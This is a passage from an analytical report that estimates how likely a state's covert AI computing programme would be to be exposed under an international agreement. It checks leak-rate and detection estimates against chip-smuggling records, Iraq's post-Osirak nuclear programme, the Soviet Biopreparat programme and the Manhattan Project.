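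On average, each centre would hold about 2,950 chips and draw around 3 MW. That is below the 10 MW at which Clymer's satellite classifier began to work, so permits can reveal sites that imagery might miss. But the documents describe plans and don't prove that the operators ever obtained the chips. Once a large site is built, other sources can help estimate its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate the capacity of a data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

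Government contracts can expose even smaller purchases. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were worth $1.7 million in total and were part of much larger contracts. That is about half the number of chips each site would hold if the example programme had a thousand sites. An earlier C4ADS (2026) study of Xinjiang, published in May, found contract documents that specified the processors and graphics cards in a school surveillance system.

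These buyers were not hiding from their own government. China does not ban the resale of chips under American export controls, so an institute there can name them in a contract without breaking local law. An agreement that China had signed would change that. Such records would probably be rarer for a programme that the state wanted to keep secret, though a local planning office or a university's purchasing department may publish a document without knowing it is sensitive.

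Trade records depend less on the suspected state, because the exporting and transit countries hold copies. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) traced six shipments worth $642,060 in total, and C4ADS found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million. So trade records reveal at least some small shipments. But the 50 shipments were worth about 0.5% of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro orders. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, because it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents.

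Comparing two countries' statistics for the same trade can reveal much larger flows. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such gaps can also arise when two customs services classify goods or assign their origin differently, and the method fails if the importing state stops publishing its figures. Transit states can supply better data than trade statistics. According to Fortune (2025), the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country.

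Investigators have to find the suspicious entries among millions of ordinary trade records. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes its two-year trial with C4ADS, which applied machine learning to public records of nuclear-related trade. In a baseline study of more than four million records, the software picked out 50 new leads, or about one per 80,000 records. During the trial, the US government added to an export control list at least ten entities that the project had identified. This shows that public data can lead to official action, but the rate of missed cases is unknown because nobody knew how many illicit traders the records contained.

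### A supplier with several customers

When several covert programmes buy from one supplier, a mistake by any of them can expose the others. The best-known example is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work and sold Iran, North Korea and Libya the technology for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The network had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai. In October 2003, Western governments had a German-owned cargo ship, the BBC China, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed parts bound for Libya. Libya publicly gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Equipment and documents from Libya then helped inspectors work out what the network had supplied to Iran.

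American and British intelligence had penetrated the network before the seizure, which is how they knew which ship to stop. Libya had opened secret talks with the two governments months earlier, and an Iranian opposition group had revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Evidence from the shared supplier therefore confirmed Libya's purchases and added detail about Iran's, but it didn't expose all three customers without earlier leads.

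A shared supplier raises q, the risk from central purchases. If each customer has an independent 5% chance of exposing the supplier, a supplier with five customers has a 23% chance of exposure. Each customer faces that full risk, however disciplined its own staff are. AI chips come from fewer manufacturers than centrifuge parts do, so covert buyers are likely to share suppliers or brokers. Verifiers who find one illicit buyer should ask for the seller's full customer list.

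### Schemes missing from the record

Like Grimes's three leaks, the smuggling cases include only schemes that were discovered, so they can show how exposure happens but not how often. Even the known triggers of exposure may be a poor sample, since prosecutors have good reasons not to reveal an informant or an intercepted message.

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions adds up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 89% of that. A few large schemes may dominate the trade, or large schemes may be easier to find. Reporting from China gives some support to the second explanation. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in 2024, many of them selling dozens of chips a month, and Epoch AI infers that much of the trade is small-scale.

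To estimate the total, Epoch AI has to assume what share of diverted computing power has been discovered. Its median estimate is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The median is based on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), not on any measurement of chip smuggling. Before any discount for false allegations, 300,000 discovered H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000 at a discovery rate of 80%, or 3 million at 10%.

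Epoch AI also estimated the trade from the number of dealers inside China and the volumes they handled. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 530,000 from the diversion cases. The two medians are close, though both ranges are wide and both estimates probably count some of the same chips.

A verifier with two separate lists of suspected purchasing schemes could similarly use their overlap to estimate the total number of schemes. If customs data yield 20 schemes, bank records yield 15 and five appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5, or 60, of which 30 remain unknown. The calculation assumes that appearing on one list makes a scheme no more or less likely to appear on the other. A well-organised state programme might well be missing from both, in which case the true total would be higher than the estimate.

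For these reasons, the 25% used for q earlier is only a starting point. Smugglers have to find customers, which makes them visible to reporters, and Epoch AI notes that a scheme run entirely by the end user is harder to learn about. A state buying for itself may therefore face a lower risk than smugglers do today, unless an agreement brings closer tracking of new chips. For a programme that has to buy its chips abroad after an agreement takes effect, a q of 10% to 50% seems reasonable. If the state hides chips it already owns, there is no new order to find, so q depends mainly on whether past sellers share their sales records.

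## Checking the estimate against Iraq's nuclear programme after the Osirak strike

Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme for almost ten years, with thousands of staff, dozens of sites and large purchases abroad. It can therefore be used to check both halves of the estimate, leaks by insiders and leads from suppliers. The case also avoids one bias in Grimes's leak rates, which come from three secrets that insiders exposed. Iraq's programme became public mainly because the country invaded Kuwait in August 1990, lost the war that followed and had to accept inspectors with sweeping powers. However, the case has its own bias, since people still write about it largely because foreign intelligence services missed so much.

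### From a bombed reactor to secret enrichment

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in a reactor, or enriched uranium, in which the share of the isotope uranium-235 has been raised far above the 0.7% found in nature. In the 1970s Iraq relied on reactors, and it bought a research reactor known as Osirak from France for its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks a state's declared nuclear material. Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak on 7 June 1981, before it had started up. Historians still dispute whether the strike delayed or hastened Iraq's progress towards a bomb.

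Accounts also disagree about whether Iraq had a weapons programme before the strike. *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Hamza, 1998) dates the programme to the early 1970s, and Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, says he wrote the original plan. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes from newer Iraqi sources that the strike triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. USC Dornsife quotes the article's description of the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized". In both accounts the programme went underground after the strike, which is the date that matters for a leak rate.

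Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), in which a strong magnet bends a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter uranium-235 lands apart from the heavier uranium-238. The United States used the technique in the 1940s but then abandoned it as uneconomic. The clearest chronology is in *Nuclear* (2004), part of the report by the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion.

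| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 1982 | The Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission sets up an enrichment office with no more than several hundred staff |
| August 1987 | One enrichment group leaves Tuwaitha for Rashdiya, in Baghdad, and begins work on centrifuges |
| Late 1987 | Construction of a large magnet plant starts at Tarmiya |
| August 1988 | Construction starts at Al Athir, a centre for designing and building the weapon |
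| January 1989 | The magnet and weapon groups, now under the industry ministry of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, become Petrochemical Project 3 |
| Early 1991 | The war ends the programme, which has several thousand staff |

### Whether the staff grew from 400 to 7,000

Writers on Iraq often repeat that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) takes these figures from a 2003 television interview with Hamza and the memoir of Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who led the programme. Hamza's reliability is disputed. Reiter records that Kamel called him a professional liar and that Albright, Hamza's co-author, came to think he had begun to exaggerate his experiences.

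Other evidence that doesn't rely on Hamza supports a rise of about this size. The Iraq Survey Group reported that the staff grew from several hundred to several thousand. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *Iraq Nuclear Facilities* cites a CIA document of August 1991 for about 7,000 people in the atomic energy commission and Petrochemical Project 3 combined. Davis and Kay, who inspected the sites, estimate 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992). The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that experts who spoke to the press in September 1991 put the workforce at 10,000 or more.

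The staff probably grew at least tenfold, and 400 and 7,000 are reasonable round numbers for the start and end, but they count different groups. The several hundred worked in one enrichment office, while NTI's figure of 7,000 includes everyone at the atomic energy commission, some of whom did declared civilian work. NTI's figure also appears to omit the factories that made parts and the centrifuge group, which reported separately to Kamel. If Davis and Kay are right that 7,000 covers only the scientists, the full workforce could have been as large as 27,000.

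The budget figures are harder to compare. Davis and Kay value the equipment and personnel used between 1981 and 1991 at $5 billion to $10 billion, so the $10 billion figure is probably the upper estimate of a ten-year total. Comparing it with $400 million as if both were yearly budgets would exaggerate the growth. Tarmiya alone had an estimated cost of $2 billion to $3 billion.

### How dispersed the programme was

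NTI counts 10 major nuclear installations and more than 20 factories and state enterprises that made equipment for them, most within 70 kilometres of Baghdad. With more than 30 sites, Iraq falls between the 10-site and 100-site versions of the computing example, but the work was far from evenly spread across those sites.

Tuwaitha remained the centre of the programme throughout, according to Davis and Kay. Iraqi engineers built several generations of magnet equipment there in the early 1980s, while IAEA inspectors were visiting two working reactors on the same grounds. *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of IAEA findings by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), also places the laser research and nearly all the chemical enrichment work at Tuwaitha. The secret programme therefore had essentially one site for its first five years, and Iraq had declared that site.

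The programme spread out when it moved from research to production. A Yugoslav firm built Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, to Iraqi specifications. Iraqi builders then used the same plans for a duplicate at Ash Sharqat, much further north. Other plants prepared uranium or machined parts. Seven thousand people worked at about thirty sites, which is more than 200 per site and at least fifteen times the largest crew assumed for a small computing site. The number of sites and the amount of work grew together, so nobody can use these figures to separate the staff each site needed from the staff the work needed, or to test the staffing formula.

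Iraq also dispersed for a different reason, which was that after 1981 it feared another air raid. Reiter describes how it asked the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, for advice on dispersing and disguising its industrial plants. Iraqi officials told the IAEA that they had studied putting reactors underground, only to protect them from air attack, and had dropped the idea because of its cost. A layout designed to survive bombing may not be good at limiting what each employee knows.

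It is unclear how well Iraq limited knowledge of the secret work. The researcher Jeremy Tamsett argued that splitting the work among several facilities made it harder for the scientists to coordinate. Reiter replies that Tamsett gives no examples, that the regime had kept its scientists apart well before 1981, and that the separation had limits afterwards. In 1984, for instance, one team presented its progress on a rival enrichment method to a group of Iraqi nuclear physicists. Knowledge of the secret work was probably fairly widespread, at least among the scientists.

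### What foreign services knew before the war

The CIA reviewed Iraq's nuclear work two years after the strike, in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983). It saw no identifiable weapons programme, though it thought Iraq had taken some steps towards one and was paying more attention to secrecy. It suspected that Iraq was interested in enriching uranium with lasers. Iraq's enrichment office was by then about a year and a half old, and its main method used magnets.

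In the same assessment, the CIA thought Iraq was unlikely to keep the construction of a reactor hidden for long, given the size of the plant and the large numbers of people and materials involved. Rahman makes a similar argument about distributed computing, but what happened over the following years counts against it. Iraq never built the reactor, but it spent about three years building two plants that were at least as conspicuous, and nobody abroad recognised them. The CIA had also judged that an Iraqi bomb depended critically on a foreign supplier providing a reactor, so its analysts had good reason to watch reactor deals but little reason to look for magnets.

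Iraq's purchases abroad gave foreign intelligence services more evidence to find. From August 1988, German engineers brought European centrifuge designs to Baghdad, and Iraq signed equipment contracts with several European firms. FAS lists imports that included 100 tons of special high-strength steel and several thousand aluminium forgings, enough for several thousand centrifuges. The Iraq Survey Group notes that outsiders knew of the centrifuge programme before 1991. It doesn't explain how they knew, but buying so much abroad gave the programme many chances to attract notice.

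The magnet programme bought far less. Iraq told the IAEA that Petrochemical Project 3 had avoided foreign help because it thought the risk of exposure outweighed the technical benefit. Davis and Kay write that Iraq similarly gave up gaseous diffusion, another enrichment method, partly because it expected the purchases to draw attention. They add that any research laboratory could buy the materials, machine tools and electronics for the magnets without a licence, but leave open whether the quantities should have alerted somebody.

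Iraq ran two secret enrichment programmes at the same time, and foreign intelligence services noticed the one that depended on imports. With only two programmes, that could be chance. The other, the magnet programme, also had some foreign help, since it used a Yugoslav builder and large iron castings from Europe. Still, the contrast fits the earlier view that buying abroad raises the risk of exposure through central purchases.

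Knowing about the centrifuges did not lead anyone to the buildings that housed them. Coalition aircraft never attacked either of the two main centrifuge sites, Rashdiya and Al Furat. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991) quotes the Pentagon's explanation that planners had taken Al Furat for a general industrial plant. Outsiders learned of the programme before they identified its sites. A hidden computing network would probably be exposed in the opposite order, with individual sites found before the network as a whole.

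| Site | Secret work | What outsiders made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha | Research and the first magnets | A declared centre, which inspectors visited throughout |
| Tarmiya | Main magnet plant | Possible centrifuge or missile factory |
| Ash Sharqat | Copy of Tarmiya | A match for the buildings at Tarmiya |
| Al Athir | Weapon design and assembly | A site for testing high explosives |
| Rashdiya | Centrifuge research | Missed during the war |
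| Al Furat | Planned centrifuge plant | An ordinary industrial plant |

The target lists for the 1991 air campaign show that the coalition's knowledge of Iraq's nuclear programme was incomplete. Planners classed 21 sites as nuclear, biological or chemical facilities, according to the GAO, the US government's audit office. Iraq's nuclear programme alone used more than 30 installations and factories. The comparison overstates the gap, because the coalition bombed some of the factories as ordinary industry without knowing about their nuclear work. A CIA paper, *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination During the Persian Gulf*, reports that Iraq also had several burial sites and warehouses for nuclear material or equipment, none of which the coalition bombed.

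### How the magnets came to light

The first useful trace came by accident during the war. Early in the air campaign, an American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. This convinced planners that the building mattered, and heavy raids followed on Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, which had identical buildings.

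Davis and Kay report that the first inspection team, which arrived in May 1991, found that four of Tarmiya's five main buildings had never held process equipment. The layout ruled out both centrifuges and missiles. But a 175 MW substation fed two transformer buildings on either side of the largest hall, and that much power in that arrangement suited rows of very large magnets. During the visit, an Iraqi fled the country and said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge EMIS project. His account made it much easier to work out what Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were for.

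In May and June, Iraqi crews repeatedly buried, dug up and moved large round objects near Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, and foreign observers suspected that these were parts of magnets. On 23 June guards refused to let inspectors into a military site at Abu Gharaib, where the inspectors had photographed boxed equipment through the fence. When they got in three days later, the site was empty. Iraq had received at least six hours' notice of every visit up to then.

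On 28 June the team went to a compound at Al Fallujah without notice. The guards again refused entry but let some inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 lorries leaving through the back. Team members drove round the compound and photographed the convoy, and Iraqis fired on them. Under pressure from the United Nations, Iraq then declared its enrichment programmes.

It's hard to say which source exposed the programme. Analysts had found Tarmiya in imagery but misread it, and inspectors had found an emptied building with an unusual amount of wiring. The defector's claim would have sounded odd without that wiring. Davis and Kay recall that some experts found the magnets hard to believe even after inspectors had begun to understand their role. The earlier formula for combining methods assumes that each could succeed alone, so it leaves out cases like this one, where several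 weak leads were convincing only together. An estimate that ignores such cases will be somewhat too low for a verifier that pools its information, and about right for one that doesn't.

Ash Sharqat also shows how one site can expose another, in this case through a shared set of building plans. A state that fits out hundreds of small computing sites to one pattern would give investigators a similar way to recognise more of them once they had found one.

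### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

Inspectors exposed the magnet programme within weeks, but exposing the rest took years. In September and October 1991 they obtained a large cache of documents that, according to FAS, gave a comprehensive view of Petrochemical Project 3. Iraq took most of the papers back by force for about six hours and later said it had removed some of them. Iraq admitted the purpose of Al Athir only after inspectors had seized documents on the weapon. It also admitted to some centrifuge work but described it as limited research at Tuwaitha and concealed Rashdiya's role.

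Kamel fled Iraq in August 1995. On 12 August the Iraqi government wrote to the IAEA, inviting its head to send a delegation and blaming Kamel for withholding information. In talks from 17 to 20 August, Iraqi officials disclosed a crash programme to build one weapon from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. The leadership had ordered it in August 1990, soon after the invasion of Kuwait. Iraq also handed over a large collection of documents and equipment, mostly related to centrifuges and weapon design. One set of these documents showed that the intelligence service had taken part in the programme, though Iraq had at first denied this, according to the United Nations (1997).

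The dates suggest that Iraq confessed before Kamel had told inspectors much. The UN interview with him that Reiter cites took place on 22 August, two days after the talks in Baghdad had ended. A government that expects a senior insider to reveal everything may decide to speak first, so one well-informed person's departure can lead to disclosure regardless of what that person says. The formulas don't include this effect. It occurs only if the state believes that inspectors will listen and that further denial will hurt it more than admission. Iraq had reason to believe both because it was trying to get economic sanctions lifted.

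### The leak rate that the case implies

A leak rate needs a count of person-years and a count of leaks. The programme ran for about nine years, from January 1982 to January 1991. If the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 by a steady percentage each year, the person-years come to

(7,000 − 400) / ln(7,000 / 400) × 9 ≈ 20,800

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth by a steady number of people each year would give 33,300. The lower figure is more realistic, because the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq took serious steps to build up the programme only in the late 1980s. Using 27,000 people for the final year would raise it to about 57,000.

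Nobody appears to have leaked the magnet programme before the war. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider magnets a major intelligence error by national agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. If an insider did report the magnets, nobody acted on it.

The earlier leak rates apply to informed people, so the person-years should count only them. No source gives the share of people in the programme who were informed, so the next table uses two assumed shares, a half and a tenth. For each share, it shows how likely nine years without a leak would have been at each of the three rates.

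| | Half of staff informed | A tenth informed |
|---|---|---|
| Informed person-years | 10,400 | 2,100 |
| Chance of silence at the low rate (4 per million) | 96% | 99% |
| Chance of silence at the middle rate (100 per million) | 35% | 81% |
| Chance of silence at the high rate (1,000 per million) | 0.003% | 13% |

The Iraqi case is strong evidence against the high rate if half the staff were informed, but only weak evidence if a tenth were. This supports the earlier judgement that the high rate suits private firms better than disciplined states. Silence was only 1.2 to 2.7 times as likely at the low rate as at the middle one, so an analyst who started out undecided between those two should lean slightly towards the low rate.

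The upper limit on the leak rate is the rate at which nine years without a leak would have had only a 5% chance. At that rate, three leaks would have been expected over the nine years. This gives 290 leaks per million informed person-years if half the staff were informed, and about 1,440 if a tenth were. Neither limit is much use on its own. A thousand guarded computing sites with 1,200 informed people in total would have a 50% chance of a leak within two years at the first rate and a 97% chance at the second.

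The count of zero leaks comes from the public record, which may have missed one. The foreign services that knew about the centrifuges may have learned of them from an insider, and intelligence agencies seldom reveal such sources. A single leak would raise the best estimate to about 100 per million, the middle rate, if half the staff were informed, and to about 480 per million if a tenth were.

The engineer who fled in May 1991 doesn't belong in the pre-war count, but his timing is weak evidence that defeat made people more willing to talk. About 7,000 people knew of or worked in the programme during the four months between the start of the bombing and his escape, which adds some 2,300 person-years. If the leak rate had never changed, a single leak would have had a one-in-ten chance of falling in that period. A simpler explanation for the timing is that before May 1991 no inspectors were in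 Iraq looking for secret sites, and a defector's story was harder to check.

Fear for relatives probably helped keep the rate low, and that fear outlasted the war. In 1991 Iraq planned a front company in Jordan to make weapon components, and Albright and Hamza write that Hamza withdrew when he learned he could not take his family. The Iraq Survey Group also found that the regime stopped former nuclear scientists from leaving their jobs or the country.

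### What carries over to computing sites

Iraq kept its magnets secret despite more exposure to leaks than a computing network might face. Under the middle estimates, a thousand guarded sites would accumulate 600 to 2,400 informed person-years over two years. Iraq kept its secret through at least 2,100 and perhaps 10,400. A verifier should therefore be wary of expecting a state of this kind to be exposed within two years simply because a thousand people know.

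Advanced AI chips are easier to trace than the materials for Iraq's magnets. Thousands of ordinary laboratories and factories bought the same goods that the magnets needed. The chips come from a handful of firms and have few other uses at such quantities. In this respect, buying chips after an agreement resembles Iraq's centrifuge programme, which outsiders noticed, while hiding chips that a state already owns is closer to the magnet programme.

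Uranium also leaves physical traces. The process buildings at Tarmiya had massive air filters suited to catching particles, and chemical residues can remain after the machinery has gone. Computing produces only heat and an electricity load, and both stop when the operators switch the chips off. But computing sites, like Tarmiya, have fixed equipment. Inspectors at Tarmiya identified an empty hall from its power supply, and the same method could expose a rented unit with far more power and cooling than its stated business needs. This would work better for larger sites than for the smallest ones.

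The earlier calculation gave outside methods an 80% chance of finding the single 100 MW site in the computing example within two years. Tarmiya's substation could carry more power than that site would draw, yet foreign services took more than three years to notice Tarmiya and then mistook its purpose. The comparison is rough, because Tarmiya never drew its full load and because a very large data centre has cooling equipment that analysts now know how to recognise. Only 8 of the 70 magnets planned for Tarmiya's main hall were running when the war began. Even so, 80% may be too high for a state that builds among other heavy industry and gives outsiders no particular reason to look.

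Analysts missed Iraq's magnet programme as much because of their assumptions as because of any lack of data. Intelligence agencies had always expected to detect such a programme early because it takes so much space and power, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. They also thought no country would choose such an outdated method. Analysts could make the same mistake about distributed training, which by Rahman's estimate uses about three times as much computing as a single cluster. They might dismiss it as wasteful, but a state that can't build openly may accept the waste, as Iraq did.

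Staff are harder to compare. Iraq needed physicists, chemists and explosives experts for a decade, and many of them had trained abroad or were known to foreign colleagues. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are its only inputs with much physical presence. He also estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance the most capable systems, few enough for intelligence services to watch the best known. In a covert network, these specialists would work at headquarters. The small sites would be staffed by guards, electricians and technicians, and nobody abroad would notice if they disappeared into secret work.

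For most of the period Iraq was also at war with Iran, so secret factories, closed military zones and unexplained purchases were normal. The whole area round Tarmiya was a closed military zone. A state that cheats on an agreement in peacetime would have less of this cover. But a verifier can't count on a war to expose the sites. Without the stray rockets, the bombing and the defeat, Iraq might well have kept its magnets secret for several more years.

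Inspection rules differ most. Before 1991 the IAEA checked only declared material, so its inspectors had no reason to enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha. The agency could have called for special inspections but never had, and Davis and Kay found no record of any treaty member asking for one in Iraq. Its policy was to keep its distance from intelligence services, so it would probably not have followed up a defector's tip. The challenge inspections in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would go much further on paper. However, Scher points out that no challenge inspection has ever taken place under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though states have no right to refuse one.

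Iraq emptied buildings with much less warning than the 24 hours the draft allows. A site with 100 H100-equivalents holds about 13 servers, which would fit in one lorry. Checks on departing vehicles are therefore essential for small sites, and observers would have to arrive before the state learns which address they want to see.

Access on this scale also took a lot of work. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate counted 573 site inspections by 34 IAEA teams between May 1991 and July 1997 (*Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687 (1991)*, 1997). That is more than 90 a year, over four times as many as the draft agreement would allow in any one state.

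## Checking the estimate against other secret programmes with many sites

Iraq's programme is a single case, and it was exposed through a war, which most programmes never face. Other secret operations with many sites include the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat, the Manhattan Project, Iran's nuclear programme, and bitcoin mining in China after the government banned it in 2021. These four differ too much to give a precise leak rate, but they can test whether programmes with more sites are exposed sooner.

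### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, came into force in March 1975. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the country signed the convention. American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site inspection from the British draft, so the treaty gave outsiders no right to enter a suspected building.

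Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. They belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. Christopher Davis's *Nuclear Blindness* (1999) lists 52 sites under Biopreparat alone, though some were workshops, garages or cover operations. Davis, a British intelligence analyst who debriefed Pasechnik, estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height and the defence ministry's own sites another 15,000. A review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) gives 65,000 for the whole programme. That is the sum of Davis's two figures, so it may not be independent.

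The programme went unconfirmed for more than 14 years after the treaty came into force, but it did attract suspicion. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty and named the Sverdlovsk laboratory. However, it blamed installations under the defence ministry, and its main text does not mention Biopreparat. It also repeated an American claim that the Soviet Union had supplied toxins for use in Southeast Asia, which later evidence has not supported. Readers who doubted that claim had a reason to doubt the report's accusation about Sverdlovsk too.

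In Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis recalls that Western analysts knew "quite a lot of the bones" of the Soviet biological weapons programme but lacked detail, and that academics were sceptical of their warnings. Proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in late October 1989. (*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the defection to March, but the other accounts agree on the autumn.) According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik showed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

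One senior insider exposed the programme and the outline of its civilian network. Britain and the United States protested to Moscow in the spring of 1990, and a joint team visited four sites in January 1991. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior deputy director of Biopreparat who later took the name Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 and gave more details. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the two defections with revealing the programme's full size. But neither defection gave outsiders access to the defence ministry's laboratories, and three of them were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

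The public learned all this more than three years after Pasechnik arrived. His name first appeared in the British press in January 1993, when The Spectator (1993) published an interview with him. Anyone who used newspapers to measure how long the programme stayed secret would have overestimated by those three years, and the same error could affect any case in which governments keep a defection secret.

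The Soviet government still did not admit to the programme after it was confirmed. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders or officials pressed the Soviet government about it. Gorbachev knew of the programme but denied it throughout this period. The 1991 visitors found that their hosts had cleaned the buildings in advance. When Davis asked about dents in the steel door of a chamber he thought was for explosive tests, the staff told him that workmen had hammered the door to make it fit.

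### How so many people kept quiet

Most of Biopreparat's staff knew little that they could have reported. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with 4,200 employees, only 30 had clearance to know that the work was for attack. The others heard a cover story, either that the institute did civilian research or that it worked on defence. The civilian story was partly true, since civilian work made up as much as 15% of activity at some sites.

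The number of people with clearances probably understates how many knew the purpose of the work. Igor Domaradsky, who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought that only an infant could have missed it. Zilinskas reports that military scientists told civilian colleagues about secret decisions while working or relaxing together. The next table therefore uses three possible shares of staff who knew. Its total of 375,000 person-years is based on the assumption that Biopreparat grew steadily from nothing to 50,000 people over 15 years, and excludes the defence ministry's staff.

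| Share informed | Informed person-years | Leak rate implied by one defection, per million | Chance of 15 silent years at the low rate (4 per million) | Same, at the middle rate (100 per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 375,000 | 2.7 | 22% | Practically nil |
| One in ten | 37,500 | 27 | 86% | 2% |
| 0.7%, as at Vector | 2,700 | 370 | 99% | 76% |

Biopreparat therefore rules out the middle rate only if a substantial share of its staff understood the work. If Vector's clearances were typical, the 50,000 employees posed no more risk of exposure than a few hundred informed people would, and their silence is unsurprising. The case is poor evidence that informed people rarely talk, but very strong evidence against estimating the risk of exposure from the total number of staff.

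The scientists also had little reason to leak out of conscience. The KGB told them that the United States was running the same kind of programme, and Zilinskas found that every former weapons scientist he and Leitenberg interviewed had attended such briefings. Many Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the treaty. This supports the earlier point that publicising an AI agreement could raise the leak rate.

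The number of sites is also a poor predictor of what happened to the Soviet network. In an earlier example, each site had a 2% chance of exposure a year. If the Soviet network grew steadily to 45 sites by 1989, it accumulated about 330 site-years, and at 2% the chance that no site was exposed would have been about 1 in 800. Even if Sverdlovsk counts as one exposed site, the rate is about 0.3% per site per year. The Soviet sites were physically visible but passed as ordinary institutes, much as a small computing site could pass as an ordinary business.

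### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs, had more than 30 sites, with its three main centres at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) puts the project's peak workforce at nearly 129,000. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of more than 500,000 workers over five years. The total is higher because about 17% of the workers left each month, so roughly four people passed through the project for every job at its peak.

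The Manhattan Project stayed secret from Germany, Japan and the American public for about three years, until the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, rumours reached Japan and also German physicists, who suspected a bomb project, but neither country got a spy inside. Compartmentation helped keep the secret. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that many workers learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

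*WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) quotes a declassified official history of the Manhattan Project that records over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless. The article also describes a later-released page of the history as flattering to the project's own investigators, and the total can include only the cases they noticed.

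At a monthly turnover of 17%, the average worker stayed about six months, so half a million workers worked about 250,000 person-years in total. That gives one recorded leak for every 170 person-years, or 6,000 per million person-years. The low leak rate for informed people is 4 per million. The two rates aren't comparable, because the first counts every indiscretion and the second counts only reports that expose the programme. Nearly all the indiscretions exposed nothing, so using the first rate to predict exposure would put it far too early.

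The Soviet Union did much better than Germany or Japan. At least seven insiders, including one in the Canadian part of the project, are known to have helped Soviet intelligence. Two of them, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test in 1949. Most of the spies acted from sympathy with communism. Hall approached the Soviets himself at the age of 19, despite vetting, censorship and the guards around the desert town where he worked.

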